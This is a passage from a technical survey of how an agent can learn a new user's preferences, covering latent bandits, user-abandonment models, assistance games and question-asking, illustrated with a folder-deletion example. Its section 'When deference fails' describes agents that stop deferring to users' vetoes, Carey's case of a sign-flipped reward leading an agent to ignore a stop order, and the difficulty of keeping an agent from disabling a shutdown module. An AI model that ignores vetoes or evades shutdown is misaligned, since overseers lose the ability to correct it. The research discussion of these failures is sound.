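If the two types are equally common, sorting by project has the best chance of pleasing a stranger, 0.65, compared with 0.5 for date and 0.35 for format. Suppose the agent sorts by project and the user complains. A project person would complain with probability 0.2 and a date person with probability 0.5, so by Bayes's rule the probability that the user is a project person falls from 0.5 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The agent switches to sorting by date, which now has a 0.63 chance of pleasing the user, compared with 0.59 for project. If the user approves, the probability of a project person falls to 0.09. After two reactions, the agent is nearly sure of the user's type, and it never had to try sorting by format, which is best for neither type.

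Sorting by project first is more likely to please the user, but sorting by date teaches the agent more about the user's type, about 0.28 bits compared with 0.07. To simplify, suppose the agent learns only from its first act. Starting with date would then lose 0.15 on the first request and gain 0.045 on each later one, so it would be worthwhile only if at least four more requests followed. An agent that expects fewer should start with project, which most people like.

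*Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways of choosing acts once the types are known. One, a form of Thompson sampling, draws a type at random according to the agent's current belief and does what suits that type best. With the stranger above, it would sort by date half the time. The other keeps a list of types that fit the user's reactions so far and picks the act with the highest predicted reward under any type on the list. It removes a type when the rewards predicted for that type are clearly higher than those observed from the user.

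For the second method, with S types, n requests and noise σ in the reactions, Hong and colleagues prove that cumulative regret is at most

3S + 2σ√(6Sn log n)

The number of acts doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for a thousand possible acts as for ten. However, this formula is also useless as a guarantee about a first meeting. With five types and reactions of like or dislike (σ = 1/2), the limit on the agent's loss over ten requests is about 41, but the agent could lose at most 10. The limit drops below the largest possible loss only after about 185 requests. The evidence that latent bandits help early on comes from experiments.

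Young and Leith (2023), in *High Accuracy and Low Regret for User-Cold-Start Using Latent Bandits*, sorted Netflix users into 16 groups by their film ratings and then simulated 1,000 new users from each group. The system asked each new user to rate a series of films. While the user's group was uncertain, it picked films whose ratings would separate the groups. As the uncertainty fell, it moved to films the user would probably enjoy. After 25 ratings, it placed between 94 and 98 per cent of users in the right group. A decision tree, which asks a fixed sequence of questions and branches on the answers, placed 77 per cent correctly. One untypical rating can send the tree down the wrong branch, and it can't go back.

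The result varied from 94 to 98 per cent depending on how long the system assumed users would stay. When it ignored the future, it reached 94 per cent with a cumulative regret of 5.1. When it assumed that nobody would leave, it reached 98 per cent, but its regret rose to 9.7 because it showed people more films they didn't like. The tree's regret was 14.8. All these newcomers behaved exactly as their group's statistics predicted, which real people won't, and 25 ratings is a lot to request from a user with a small task such as sorting a folder.

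### When the types are wrong

Types learned from earlier users can mislead the agent. If every estimated reward may be off by ε, Hong and colleagues' limit grows by 2ε per request. With an error of 0.05, the agent could therefore lose 0.1 in reward on every request, however long it serves the user. In the worst tenth of their simulation runs with large errors, algorithms that treated the types as accurate did worse than algorithms that learned from scratch. A version that also tracked its uncertainty about the types did better than both.

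People of the same type can still react differently. A demanding project person might approve of sorting by project only half the time and of sorting by date one time in ten. Sorting by project is still best for this user, but in the table, date people approve of it half the time. The agent therefore starts to believe the user is a date person, sorts by date, gets complaints and drifts back. This cycle repeats indefinitely, and the agent uses the wrong method for about one request in six.

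Carlsson and colleagues address this by storing only the order in which each type ranks the acts and letting each user have their own scale. They tested the method on film ratings, with users in 60 groups. The usual latent bandit's regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds, while their method soon made few mistakes. Their method also beat learning from scratch over 500 rounds when tested on people's actual average ratings, which didn't fit any of the stored rankings exactly.

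More types would describe people better but take longer to tell apart. Maillard and Mannor consider a service whose users come from many types at once. They prove that if there are too many types for the number of interactions, no algorithm can prevent regret from growing in proportion to the number of interactions.

### A user who leaves at the first mistake

The methods so far assume that the user stays while the agent learns about them. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) drops that assumption. Its examples are newsletters and phone notifications, where the sender gains by sending more until the recipient has had enough and unsubscribes for good.

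In their model, an agent chooses a number x in each round. For a personal agent, x could be how much it does on its own initiative, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything it can think of. The user has a fixed, hidden threshold θ. If x is at most θ, the agent earns an average reward of r(x) and the user stays. Otherwise, the agent earns nothing and the user leaves for ever. The agent knows r and F(x), the share of users whose threshold is below x. A reward one round later is worth γ times as much, with the discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the expected discounted total.

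It seems sensible to begin gently and do a little more each time the user stays. Johari and Schmit prove that this gains nothing. The best policy is to choose the same x in every round, namely the one that maximises

r(x) × (1 − F(x))

This is the expected reward of a single round with a stranger. The discount factor doesn't appear in it, so the agent should act the same way whether it cares only about today or about the next ten years.

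They argue by comparing a gradual policy with one that skips a step. Suppose the best policy chose y in one round and a larger number, z, in the next. Let W be the value of the best plan for an agent that knows only that the user tolerates y. By assumption, this plan begins with z.

- If the threshold is below y, the user leaves at once under either policy, and neither earns anything.
- If the threshold is y or higher, the gradual policy earns r(y) now and starts the plan a round later, for a total of r(y) + γW. Starting the plan immediately earns W.

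An agent that knows the user tolerates y could choose y forever, which is worth r(y)/(1 − γ), so W is at least that much. Therefore W is at least r(y) + γW, and the agent loses nothing by skipping the gentle step. The agent can skip all the other gentle steps for the same reason. It also has no reason to reduce x later, because whatever the user has tolerated once stays safe.

The agent can use what it learns from a gentle opening only if the user stays, and in that case it would have done better to start with z.

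Suppose that thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that r(x) = x, and that γ = 0.9. The agent maximises x(1 − x), so it chooses 1/2. Half of all users tolerate this and are worth 0.5 a round, or 5 in total after discounting, so a new user is worth 2.5 on average. An agent that opened at 1/4 and then moved to 1/2 would average 2.4375. Per new user, it would gain an average of 0.0625 from those with thresholds between 1/4 and 1/2, who would stay for one round, but lose 0.125 in that round from those who would have accepted 1/2 at the start.

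The best policy drives away half of all new users with its first act, which may be acceptable for a newsletter. Johari and Schmit count only what the sender earns, so a user who leaves is worth 0, even if permanent harm drove them away. If we also subtract D points for each departure, the comparison above still holds and the best policy is still constant, but the agent now maximises 10x(1 − x) − Dx. With D = 5 it should choose x = 1/4 instead of 1/2, and with D = 10 or more it should do nothing on its own initiative. The agent should still not start gently and then escalate, but it may have to be gentle throughout.

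The result also depends on the threshold being fixed. Johari and Schmit consider the opposite case, in which the user has a new, independent threshold in every round. The best x is again constant, but it now maximises r(x)(1 − F(x)) / (1 − γ(1 − F(x))). In the same example, the agent should choose about 0.24, and a new user is worth only 0.58. This x is less than half what the agent would choose if the threshold were fixed, because an action the user tolerated in one round may exceed the threshold in the next. For users with a fixed limit and some day-to-day variation, the best policy escalates, but a constant one comes close to it if the variation is small.

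### When an annoyed user may stay

Many people complain, or ignore a notification, before they give up on a program. In Johari and Schmit's second model, a user whose threshold the agent crosses stays with probability p and leaves with probability 1 − p. The agent earns nothing in that round but sees that it went too far. (One passage calls p the probability of abandonment, but it concerns the case p = 0.5, where the two are equal.)

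Gradual learning is now useful. At any time, the agent knows a, the largest x the user has tolerated, and b, the smallest x that has annoyed them, so the threshold lies between a and b. The best policy is to try a value in between, then move up if the user is content, or down if the user is annoyed but stays. This resembles bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly narrowing the range it can be in.

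But the policy stops before it has found the threshold. In the example with evenly spread thresholds, a short calculation shows where. Choosing a for ever is worth a/(1 − γ). Raising it by a tiny amount e gains e/(1 − γ) if the user accepts. The chance of crossing the threshold is e/(b − a), and a user who is annoyed costs the agent everything except the fraction pγ of what it had. Trying more is therefore not worthwhile once

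b − a ≤ (1 − pγ) × a

With p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the agent stops when the remaining gap is at most 55 per cent of what it knows the user accepts. For a user who never complains, b stays at 1 and x rises towards 0.645, so a user who would have accepted 0.9 never gets it. With p = 0, the same rule gives 1/2, as in the first model. Even with p = 1, when nobody leaves, the agent stops at a gap of 10 per cent, because a round without reward outweighs the small improvement it could still find. Johari and Schmit call this *partial learning* and prove that it occurs for a broad class of threshold distributions and reward functions.

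They computed how the opening depends on p. If an annoyed user will almost certainly stay, the agent should open above the constant policy's choice, aiming at tolerant users, because it will probably get a second chance with the others. If an annoyed user will probably leave and the future matters a lot, the agent should open below that choice, because even a user with a low threshold is worth a lot over a long time. With p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the numerical solution to the example is an opening of a little over 0.4 and a value of about 3.0 for a new user, compared with 2.5 when annoyed users always leave.

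In a middle case, the user has limited patience. Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh (2021), in *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience*, model users who each forgive a fixed number of mistakes before leaving. The best policy again adapts to each user's reactions. The paper also covers unreliable feedback, where a user may tolerate a mistake silently, so the agent doesn't know how much patience is left.

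### Learning the population from successive users

Johari and Schmit's agent knows the distribution of users' thresholds before it meets anyone. An agent without that knowledge has to learn the distribution from one user after another, and the first users are treated worse while it learns. The task is the same as finding the best price for a product when each buyer has a secret limit. The seller learns only whether a buyer accepted the price, just as the agent learns only whether a user stayed.

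Their solution treats a grid of possible values of x as the options of a bandit, gives each new user one constant value, and applies UCB across users. With n users, cumulative regret grows no faster than √(n log n), and no method that uses a constant value for each user can do much better than √n. They left open whether a method that varies x for the same user could beat √n.

In the conference version of their paper, Schmit and Johari (2018) simulated 2,000 users with evenly spread thresholds. On their scale, an agent that knew the distribution would earn 500. UCB fell short of that by 90.1 on average, and an improved version of it by 61.1. A third method earned nothing from the first 110 users but learned each one's exact threshold, then used the best constant value for everyone else. It fell short by only 37.2, of which 27.5 came from the first 110 users, so the remaining 1,890 got nearly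 the best treatment that a constant policy allows.

The same trade-off arises in learning types. In *Latent Contextual Bandits and their Application to Personalized Recommendations for New Users*, Zhou and Brunskill (2016) start with no types, so the system learns about its first users with an ordinary bandit algorithm. Shortening this phase makes the types less accurate, which hurts later users, while lengthening it gives more early users poor service. They point out that a company with records of past users can skip this phase. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) carries what a system learned from one group of users over to the next, but its main measure is still total reward, and users' continued participation is secondary.

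With patient users, Rangi and colleagues find that the number of rounds a person waits for personal treatment depends on their stock of patience and doesn't grow with the number of users. The agent's total regret grows roughly as n^(2/3), faster than √n, but it is measured against an agent that adapts to each individual, which is a harder standard. They add that their results extend to services that learn a user's threshold from an exit questionnaire, which comes too late to help that user but improves the prior for the next one.

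### Users who leave and come back

*Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2022) models short-video services, where a person watches for a while, leaves and returns later. The chance of leaving depends on whether the user liked the current item and the one before it. The goal is to show as many liked items per visit as possible.

After a liked item, their algorithm rates each option by an optimistic estimate, which favours options it has rarely tried. After a disliked item, it uses a pessimistic estimate, which favours options with a good record. In an extreme case from the paper, the user leaves only after two disliked items in a row. Suppose the user likes the best option 90 per cent of the time and another option 80 per cent of the time. Choosing the second option once loses 1 liked item on average if the user liked the previous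 item, and 10 if not, because a second disliked item in a row ends the visit.

Under conditions like these, the algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits. Johari and Schmit's result is much more discouraging, but their model describes a different risk. In it, the acts that earn most are also the most likely to drive the user away. In Yang and colleagues' model, the option people like best also keeps them there, and users who leave come back, so the agent can use what it learned from a failure on the next visit. The advice on timing is the part that is useful for a user who may not return. If an agent is going to try a new way of sorting files, it should do so just after a success, and it should go back to its safest method after a complaint.

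### If the agent can also ask

In both of Johari and Schmit's models, the agent can learn a user's limit only by taking an action that might exceed it. A question could reveal the limit without that risk, which changes several of their conclusions.

In the first model, with evenly spread thresholds and γ = 0.9, the agent could choose exactly each user's threshold if users stated it truthfully. The average threshold is 1/2 and nobody would leave, so a new user would be worth 5 instead of 2.5. A constant policy would no longer be best, because the agent would treat each user differently from the start. Asking beats the constant policy as long as the question drives away fewer than half of the users.

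Future rounds made no difference to the best act, but they greatly increase the value of asking a question. An answer is worth 0.25/(1 − γ), which is 0.25 if there will be only one round, 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and 25 at γ = 0.99, because the user answers once and the agent benefits in every later round. An agent that weighs a question only against the current request will therefore ask too little at the start of a long relationship.

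Few people could give a number for how much initiative they will accept, but the agent can also learn from a yes-or-no question. The best single question is whether the user would accept x = 2/3. If the user says yes, the agent chooses 2/3 forever at no risk. If the user says no, the agent chooses 1/3 and loses half of those users. This question raises the expected value of a new user by 0.83, to 3.33, and the agent drives away a third of all users instead of half. A second yes-or-no question adds 0.83 after a yes but only 0.56 after a no, which averages about 0.65. If asking a question reduces a user's value by 0.7, the agent should ask a second one only after a yes, and never a third. So even an agent that can ask should stop asking while it knows the user's threshold only roughly.

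Questions make less difference in a latent bandit, because the agent can already learn the user's type from ordinary acts at little risk. Asking the stranger with the documents whether they look for things by date or by project would raise the chance of approval on the first request from 0.65 to 0.8. It would help less on later requests, because the agent would have learned much of this from the user's reactions. Young and Leith's system already works partly by asking, since it asks users to rate films and their ratings separate the groups.

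In Yang and colleagues' model, a second mistake is most harmful after a complaint. If the agent could ask questions, it could ask what went wrong at that point instead of falling back on its safest option. But a user who is already annoyed may see the question as another mistake.

All these gains depend on users being able to predict what will annoy them. People often discover their limits only when somebody crosses them, so an agent will probably get more reliable answers by asking about a particular act ("Shall I sort the subfolders too?") than by asking how much it may do in general.

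## The user as a partner who chooses what to reveal

In the models so far, users answer and complain with fixed probabilities, whatever they think the agent will do. Real users choose their words based on what they expect from the agent. Someone who expects it to delete files at once will word a request more carefully than someone who expects a question first. The agent should therefore interpret the same wording differently depending on what the user expects it to do.

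### One goal, known to one player

In an *assistance game*, the user and agent share one goal, but only the user knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition. The game begins with a randomly drawn starting state and set of reward parameters, θ, which represent the user type. The user sees θ and the agent doesn't, though both know how likely each θ was. In every round, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Each tries to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

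The agent's payoff is the user's actual reward, so it gains by learning θ and the user gains by teaching it. In one of the paper's examples, a user makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, while the agent watches. The agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the user and a paperclip 0.49. If she ignores the agent, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the agent follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her items are worth 1, but the agent then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55.

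Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map to show it which places are valuable. A demonstrator who went straight to the best place and stayed there taught the robot little about anywhere else. The robot did better afterwards if the demonstrator visited every good area, though the demonstrator collected less that way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger games and found the same pattern, in which users teach and agents interpret their acts as teaching.

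A player's *policy* is a rule for what to do in every situation. Finding the best pair of policies is hard because each depends on the other. But if we fix the user's policy, for example by stating how likely each type is to send each message, the user becomes part of the agent's surroundings. The agent then faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see part of the situation, in this case θ. We fixed the user's policy in all the earlier calculations about the folder, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do it for conversations by having a language model play the user.

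Finding the best pair of rules also reduces to solving a POMDP, as if a coordinator had given both players their rules before the user learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the agent then needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ, not the full history of the game. POMDPs are still difficult to solve, and a new user has not been given rules coordinated with the agent's.

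### A deletion the user can veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when an agent will let a user stop it. The agent moves first and can act without consulting the user, switch itself off, or announce the act and let the user allow or veto it. The act is worth U to the user, who knows U, and switching off is worth 0.

In the folder case, let the act be deletion and let archiving take the place of switching off. Relative to archiving, deletion gains a remover 4 and loses a keeper 108. The three moves are worth

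- delete at once: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−108) = −7.2
- archive without proposing anything: 0
- propose deletion, and archive if the user vetoes it: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6

The last figure equals the value of perfect information, because the agent learns whether U is negative from whether a rational user vetoes the act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, as with other free information, proposing the act to a rational user is never worse than either alternative. This holds even when the agent is confident, but only because the game leaves out the burden on the user's attention.

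Proposing is useful only because the user's choice depends on U. If a coin toss decided whether the deletion went ahead, proposing it would be worth −3.6, the average of −7.2 and 0, which is worse than archiving. An agent that regards a veto as a random interruption therefore has no reason to give the user a chance to veto.

Users who sometimes choose wrongly fall between these cases. In the paper's model, a user allows the act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic they are. Applied to the folder, this gives:

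| β | Removers who allow deletion | Keepers who allow deletion | Value of proposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 3.60 |
| 2 | 88% | almost 0% | 3.17 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.002% | 2.16 |
| 50 | 52% | 10% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 51% | 25% | −0.90 |

These users err mostly when little is at stake. At β = 10, two removers in five veto a deletion they would have liked, but only about one keeper in 50,000 approves a disastrous one. If both types erred at the same rate, as assumed earlier, proposing would be worthless at 25 per cent. The equal rate is probably the safer assumption for a new user, because a keeper who approves without reading doesn't know that anything is at stake. In some cases the agent shouldn't offer a veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

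The user must also know what the act would do. If the agent has found an identical copy of the folder on another disk, a user who wants to keep the files but doesn't know about the copy will veto a harmless deletion. The agent should mention the copy when it proposes the deletion, because otherwise the veto reflects the user's ignorance as well as their wishes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent was most useful when its uncertainty about a user matched the evidence. In their test, the designer knew how wishes vary among customers but not which customer the agent would meet. Exaggerating the agent's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer, which may seem safest, but made it less useful. The harm was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

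### What the first message leaves out

A stranger who wanted the files kept could have said so, so not saying it is evidence that they want the files removed. The prior of 0.9 already includes this evidence, because it is the share of people who want the files removed among those who send exactly these four words.

Suppose that 1,200 people ask an agent to empty a folder, and 900 want the files gone while 300 want a copy kept. If 200 of those 300 add "but keep a copy", 1,000 people send the bare message, and 900 of them want the files gone. The missing clause therefore raises the probability that a user wants the files gone from 0.75 to 0.9. Bayes's rule applies to an omission just as it does to a remark, so to make this update the agent only needs to know how often each type of user would leave the clause out.

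But that depends on what users expect. If they have learned that the agent always asks before deleting, a keeper can leave the clause out and wait for the question. If all 300 keepers do so, the bare message is no evidence, and the probability that the user is a remover stays at 0.75. If users believe that the agent deletes at once, nearly every keeper will add the clause. If only three forget, the probability of a remover after a bare message is 900/903, or 0.997, and the agent should delete at once.

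Suppose that adding the clause takes a keeper 3 units of effort, because they have to foresee the misunderstanding, while answering a question still takes 2. If we ignore corrections, two conventions are possible.

| | Remover | Keeper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users write the bare message and the agent asks | 8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Keepers add the clause and the agent takes messages literally | 10 | 5 | 8.75 |

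Each convention is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. If the agent's policy is to ask, a keeper who adds the clause gets 5 instead of 6, and if its policy is to take messages literally, a keeper who leaves the clause out gets −100. The agent's habits affect the messages it receives, so users of an agent that asks about everything will learn to explain less.

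### Partners who have agreed on nothing

An equilibrium assumes that each player knows the other's policy. A new user doesn't know the agent's policy and may bring habits from a different program. A keeper who is used to being asked will send the bare message to a literal agent and lose the files. The opposite mismatch does little harm, because a remover who expects a literal agent but meets one that asks gets 8 instead of 10, and a keeper who adds the clause gets 5 from either agent.

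This makes the literal convention risky for an agent that meets strangers, although it has the higher average payoff. Once more than about 6 per cent of keepers leave out the clause, asking is better. If the agent can archive first and a correction lowers the payoff by 1, the limit is about 3 per cent. Archiving first also gives removers 9 and keepers at least 5, whichever convention they follow.

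Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their paper on assistance games. Their optimal pair of policies assumes that the user and agent coordinate perfectly beforehand, and they call it clearly infeasible to program both players in reality. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, made it a separate research problem to build agents that can work with many kinds of unfamiliar teammates without a strategy developed in advance. Stone's slides contrast this with teams that have practised together or reached a "locker room agreement".

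The best agreements can be the least useful to outsiders. A user and an agent could agree that "clear" means delete and "clear out" means archive. The user would then not need to add a clause, the agent would not need to ask a question, and the average would rise to 9.5. But the opposite code would work equally well, so a stranger has no way to know which one the agent uses.

Hu and colleagues (2020) studied this difficulty as zero-shot coordination, or cooperating with a new partner at the first attempt. In their simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match is worth 1 point on any of nine levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Programs that train together settle on one of the nine, but two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random will match only one time in nine. Strangers should choose the tenth lever, because it is the only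 one they can both single out. In the folder example, asking a question in ordinary words is a similar choice. "Shall I delete the files, or store them somewhere else?" is less efficient than a private code, but a stranger can understand it.

### Helping strangers build houses

For years researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it block by block. The assistant can't see the plan, but it can watch, move, and place or break blocks. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each wrong one.

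PPO, a standard learning method that adjusts an agent's behaviour directly from its rewards, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions.

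Training requires a fixed model of the user, and the assistant's performance depended heavily on which model was used. Simulated users who planned almost perfectly finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Assistants trained with these near-perfect users did worst. The best user model combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 sessions. With this model as the user, the trained assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the user's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only about 3 per cent.

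Sixteen people then each built a house that the assistant had not seen in training. They built it alone and with three helpers, without being told who or what the helpers were. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the new assistant 3.1 on average, the imitating one 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

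This is good evidence that an agent can infer a stranger's goal from their actions, without asking questions. It is weaker evidence about folders, because a player can remove a wrong block with one action, so the assistant could guess at little risk. The assistant also had a suitable prior, since the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses.

### What two learners can guarantee

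In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked how quickly a user and an agent who start without a shared language can learn to cooperate. In each of T rounds, the user has a preference and chooses an act or message. The agent sees only that act or message, responds, and learns the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The user's preferences may change between rounds and come in any order, but they don't react to what the user or the agent does.

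The paper defines *assistance regret* by comparing the two players with the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight. Over T rounds, its algorithms guarantee about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of that pair's reward, minus a shortfall that grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the user and agent begin with a shared code for announcing a change of policy, the shortfall grows only as T^(1/2), the best possible rate. Over 10,000 rounds, the code reduces the shortfall per round from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constant factors. It is an open question whether a user and agent could achieve the T^(1/2) rate without a shared code.

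No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than the 63 per cent, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. When there are few messages and many preferences, the players must choose which preferences to serve well, and the number of possible policy pairs grows exponentially.

The user's algorithm works out a good pair of policies, one for each player, then follows its own and rarely changes course. The agent keeps a separate record for each message and adapts quickly when its usual response stops working. This arrangement is plausible for human users too, since an agent can't learn what a user's words mean if the meaning keeps shifting.

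For a new user, though, this guarantee is even weaker than those for bandits. It holds only if the user runs the prescribed algorithm, which no real user does. The bound on the shortfall also grows with the number of messages and acts. With ten of each, it is at least 100 × T^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithms, which exceeds the largest possible loss until the players have met more than a hundred million times.

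### When deference fails

One objection to the off-switch game, which seems to show that an agent unsure of its user's wishes will accept being stopped, is that this deference fades as the agent learns. Suppose that 1 per cent of users of either type answer a proposal wrongly. Once the agent is more than about 99.96 per cent sure that the user is a remover, it does better to delete without proposing, even if proposing carries no penalty, because it expects to lose more from mistaken vetoes than it gains from justified ones.

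Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found the same in simulations of an agent that infers the user's preferences from repeated orders. It obeyed less over time, until it followed only the orders that really were best. They regard this as a benefit, since an agent that always obeys can never do better than its user's mistaken orders. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the resulting dispute over whether the behaviour is a feature or a bug. Fading deference is a smaller worry at a first meeting because the agent has had little chance to learn about this user. Any excessive confidence must come from its prior or its table of values.

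Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects to the theorems' assumption that the agent reasons from a correct prior and a correct account of what the reward depends on. In his example, one agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function and counts a large loss as a large gain. To such an agent, the harmful act seems to benefit every possible user, so no order to stop can change its decision. In the folder case, this would happen if a programmer entered a keeper's −100 as +100. Deletion would then look best for both types, so the agent, though still uncertain of the user's type, would see no value in asking and would ignore a veto.

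*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it will learn the user's actual preferences.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, an agent whose model left out something the user cared about obeyed less than it should have. An agent whose model included irrelevant extras obeyed more, and still learned the right preferences in the end. Designers should therefore allow for too many kinds of wish rather than too few. Milli and colleagues also suggest that the agent obey every order at first, for example the first ten, and check whether its model would have led it to follow them. If not, the model is probably missing something and the agent should go on obeying. This suits a new user well when the order is clear, as "keep those" is, but it doesn't tell the agent what "clear out" means.

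Carey replies that such a check can fail too. Suppose an agent's records list archiving and deletion under one heading, "clear". It watches a user archive ten folders, finds that it predicted every act correctly, and then deletes the eleventh. Carey would prefer a small, separately verified module that carries out a shutdown command whatever the rest of the system has concluded. The agent must also have no incentive to avoid or disable the module, which he shows is hard to arrange. For files, an external permission system that blocked unconfirmed deletions would serve a similar purpose, and it would work even if the −100 had the wrong sign.

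Another objection is that the off-switch game assumes the user can always say which of two results is better, or that they are equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that a person may be unable to compare some options. For example, someone may be unable to rank keeping a dead relative's letters against deleting them. If the agent insists on an answer, this user may say "delete" one day and "keep" the next.

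Benavoli and colleagues prove that an agent which assumes complete preferences will take such a person for someone who makes mistakes. Because a user's mistakes reduce the value of asking, the agent may stop consulting the user about the choices they find hardest. The paper concludes that agents must be able to represent incomplete preferences. An agent with a new user should therefore accept "I can't decide" as an answer and, in this case, leave the letters where they are.

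## One opening policy for many different users

If a thousand strangers send only the message "clear out this folder", an agent that can't tell them apart treats them all alike, so its designer has in effect chosen one rule for all of them. The calculation is the same as for a single user, but the probabilities, which come from records of earlier users, now represent numbers of people. A 10 per cent chance that one stranger wants the files kept means that about a hundred of the thousand do.

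In the programmers' tool, where 99 per cent of senders are removers, deleting at once has a higher expected utility (8.9) than asking (8.0), ignoring corrections. Among a thousand users, deleting at once saves 990 removers the few seconds it takes to answer a question, a total gain of 1,980 points. But it also destroys the files of the ten keepers, who each end up 106 points worse off than if the agent had asked, a total loss of 1,060.

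The risk that the agent will act against a user's wishes is 1 per cent only from the agent's point of view. Users know what they want, and one who wants old files kept and understands the rule would see a certain loss. This makes it hard to defend the policy as a small risk that each user accepts in return for convenience, as people do when they drive to work. A better defence is that everyone sends many requests and is in the majority for most of them, so the losses even out over time. That requires unusual wishes to be spread evenly among people, and they probably aren't, since someone who wants old files kept is likely to want old emails and photographs kept too.

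### Ten preferences and two kinds of traveller

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) builds a model around such clusters of wishes. In one example, a user asks a language model to plan a trip but leaves n yes-or-no preferences open, such as whether they would pay for the expensive version of each activity. A share α of users belongs to a cluster we can call lavish, and the rest belong to one we can call thrifty. Lavish users start with "yes" on every preference and thrifty users with "no". Each preference then flips independently with probability p, which is below one half, so a thrifty user may still want one expensive dinner. The agent knows α and p but not which cluster the user belongs to.

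The agent asks about k of the preferences, guesses the rest and gets B of them wrong. The user's utility is

U = n − k − B

The agent gains 1 point for each preference it gets right and loses 1 for each question it asks. Asking about a preference ensures that the agent gets it right, but the net gain is zero, whereas a guess might have earned the point. A question is therefore worthwhile only if the answer improves the agent's other guesses enough to make up for that lost chance.

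The agent may not directly ask which cluster the user belongs to. Park and colleagues explain that the clusters may have no clear names and that some people would rather not reveal how much money they have.

Suppose that the clusters are equally large. Without a question, each guess is right half the time, so the expected utility is n/2. After one question, the agent guesses that the other n − 1 preferences match the answer. Any one of them matches if neither it nor the answer flipped, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both flipped, which has probability p². These add up to 1 − 2p(1 − p), so one question yields

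(n − 1)(1 − 2p(1 − p))

Suppose a user has ten preferences, each with probability p of differing from the user's cluster. If p = 0.1, asking about one activity gives an expected score of 7.38, compared with 5 for silence. If p = 0.4, asking gives 4.68, so the agent should say nothing. The two policies tie at p = 1/3. Above that, people follow their cluster so loosely that one answer reveals too little about the other nine activities to justify asking.

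If the clusters are equal, a second question never helps. If its answer agrees with the first, the agent's guess stays the same, and if it contradicts the first, the agent is as uncertain as it was before asking anything. A third answer can break the tie, but the extra questions are worth asking only when many guesses depend on the result. With thirty preferences and p = 0.2, asking no questions yields 15, asking one yields 19.7 and asking three yields 19.9.

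### When nine in ten are alike

Now suppose nine in ten travellers are lavish, with ten preferences and p = 0.05. An agent that asks no questions plans an expensive trip for everyone.

| | Lavish (9 in 10) | Thrifty (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question, all expensive | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| No question, half expensive | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One question, then match the answer | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

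Asking one question would raise a thrifty traveller's score from 0.5 to 8.1 but lower each lavish traveller's by 1.4. Lavish travellers are nine times as common, so asking nothing gives the better average. Park and colleagues find that when the majority makes up 90 per cent of users and there are only three or six preferences, asking nothing is best for every value of p.

When p = 0, everyone follows their cluster exactly, so silence yields nα and one question yields n − 1. The question is therefore worthwhile only if n(1 − α) > 1, which means the minority must make up more than 1/n of users. If one user in ten is thrifty, the request must leave more than ten preferences open. At p = 0.05, it must leave at least 21 open.

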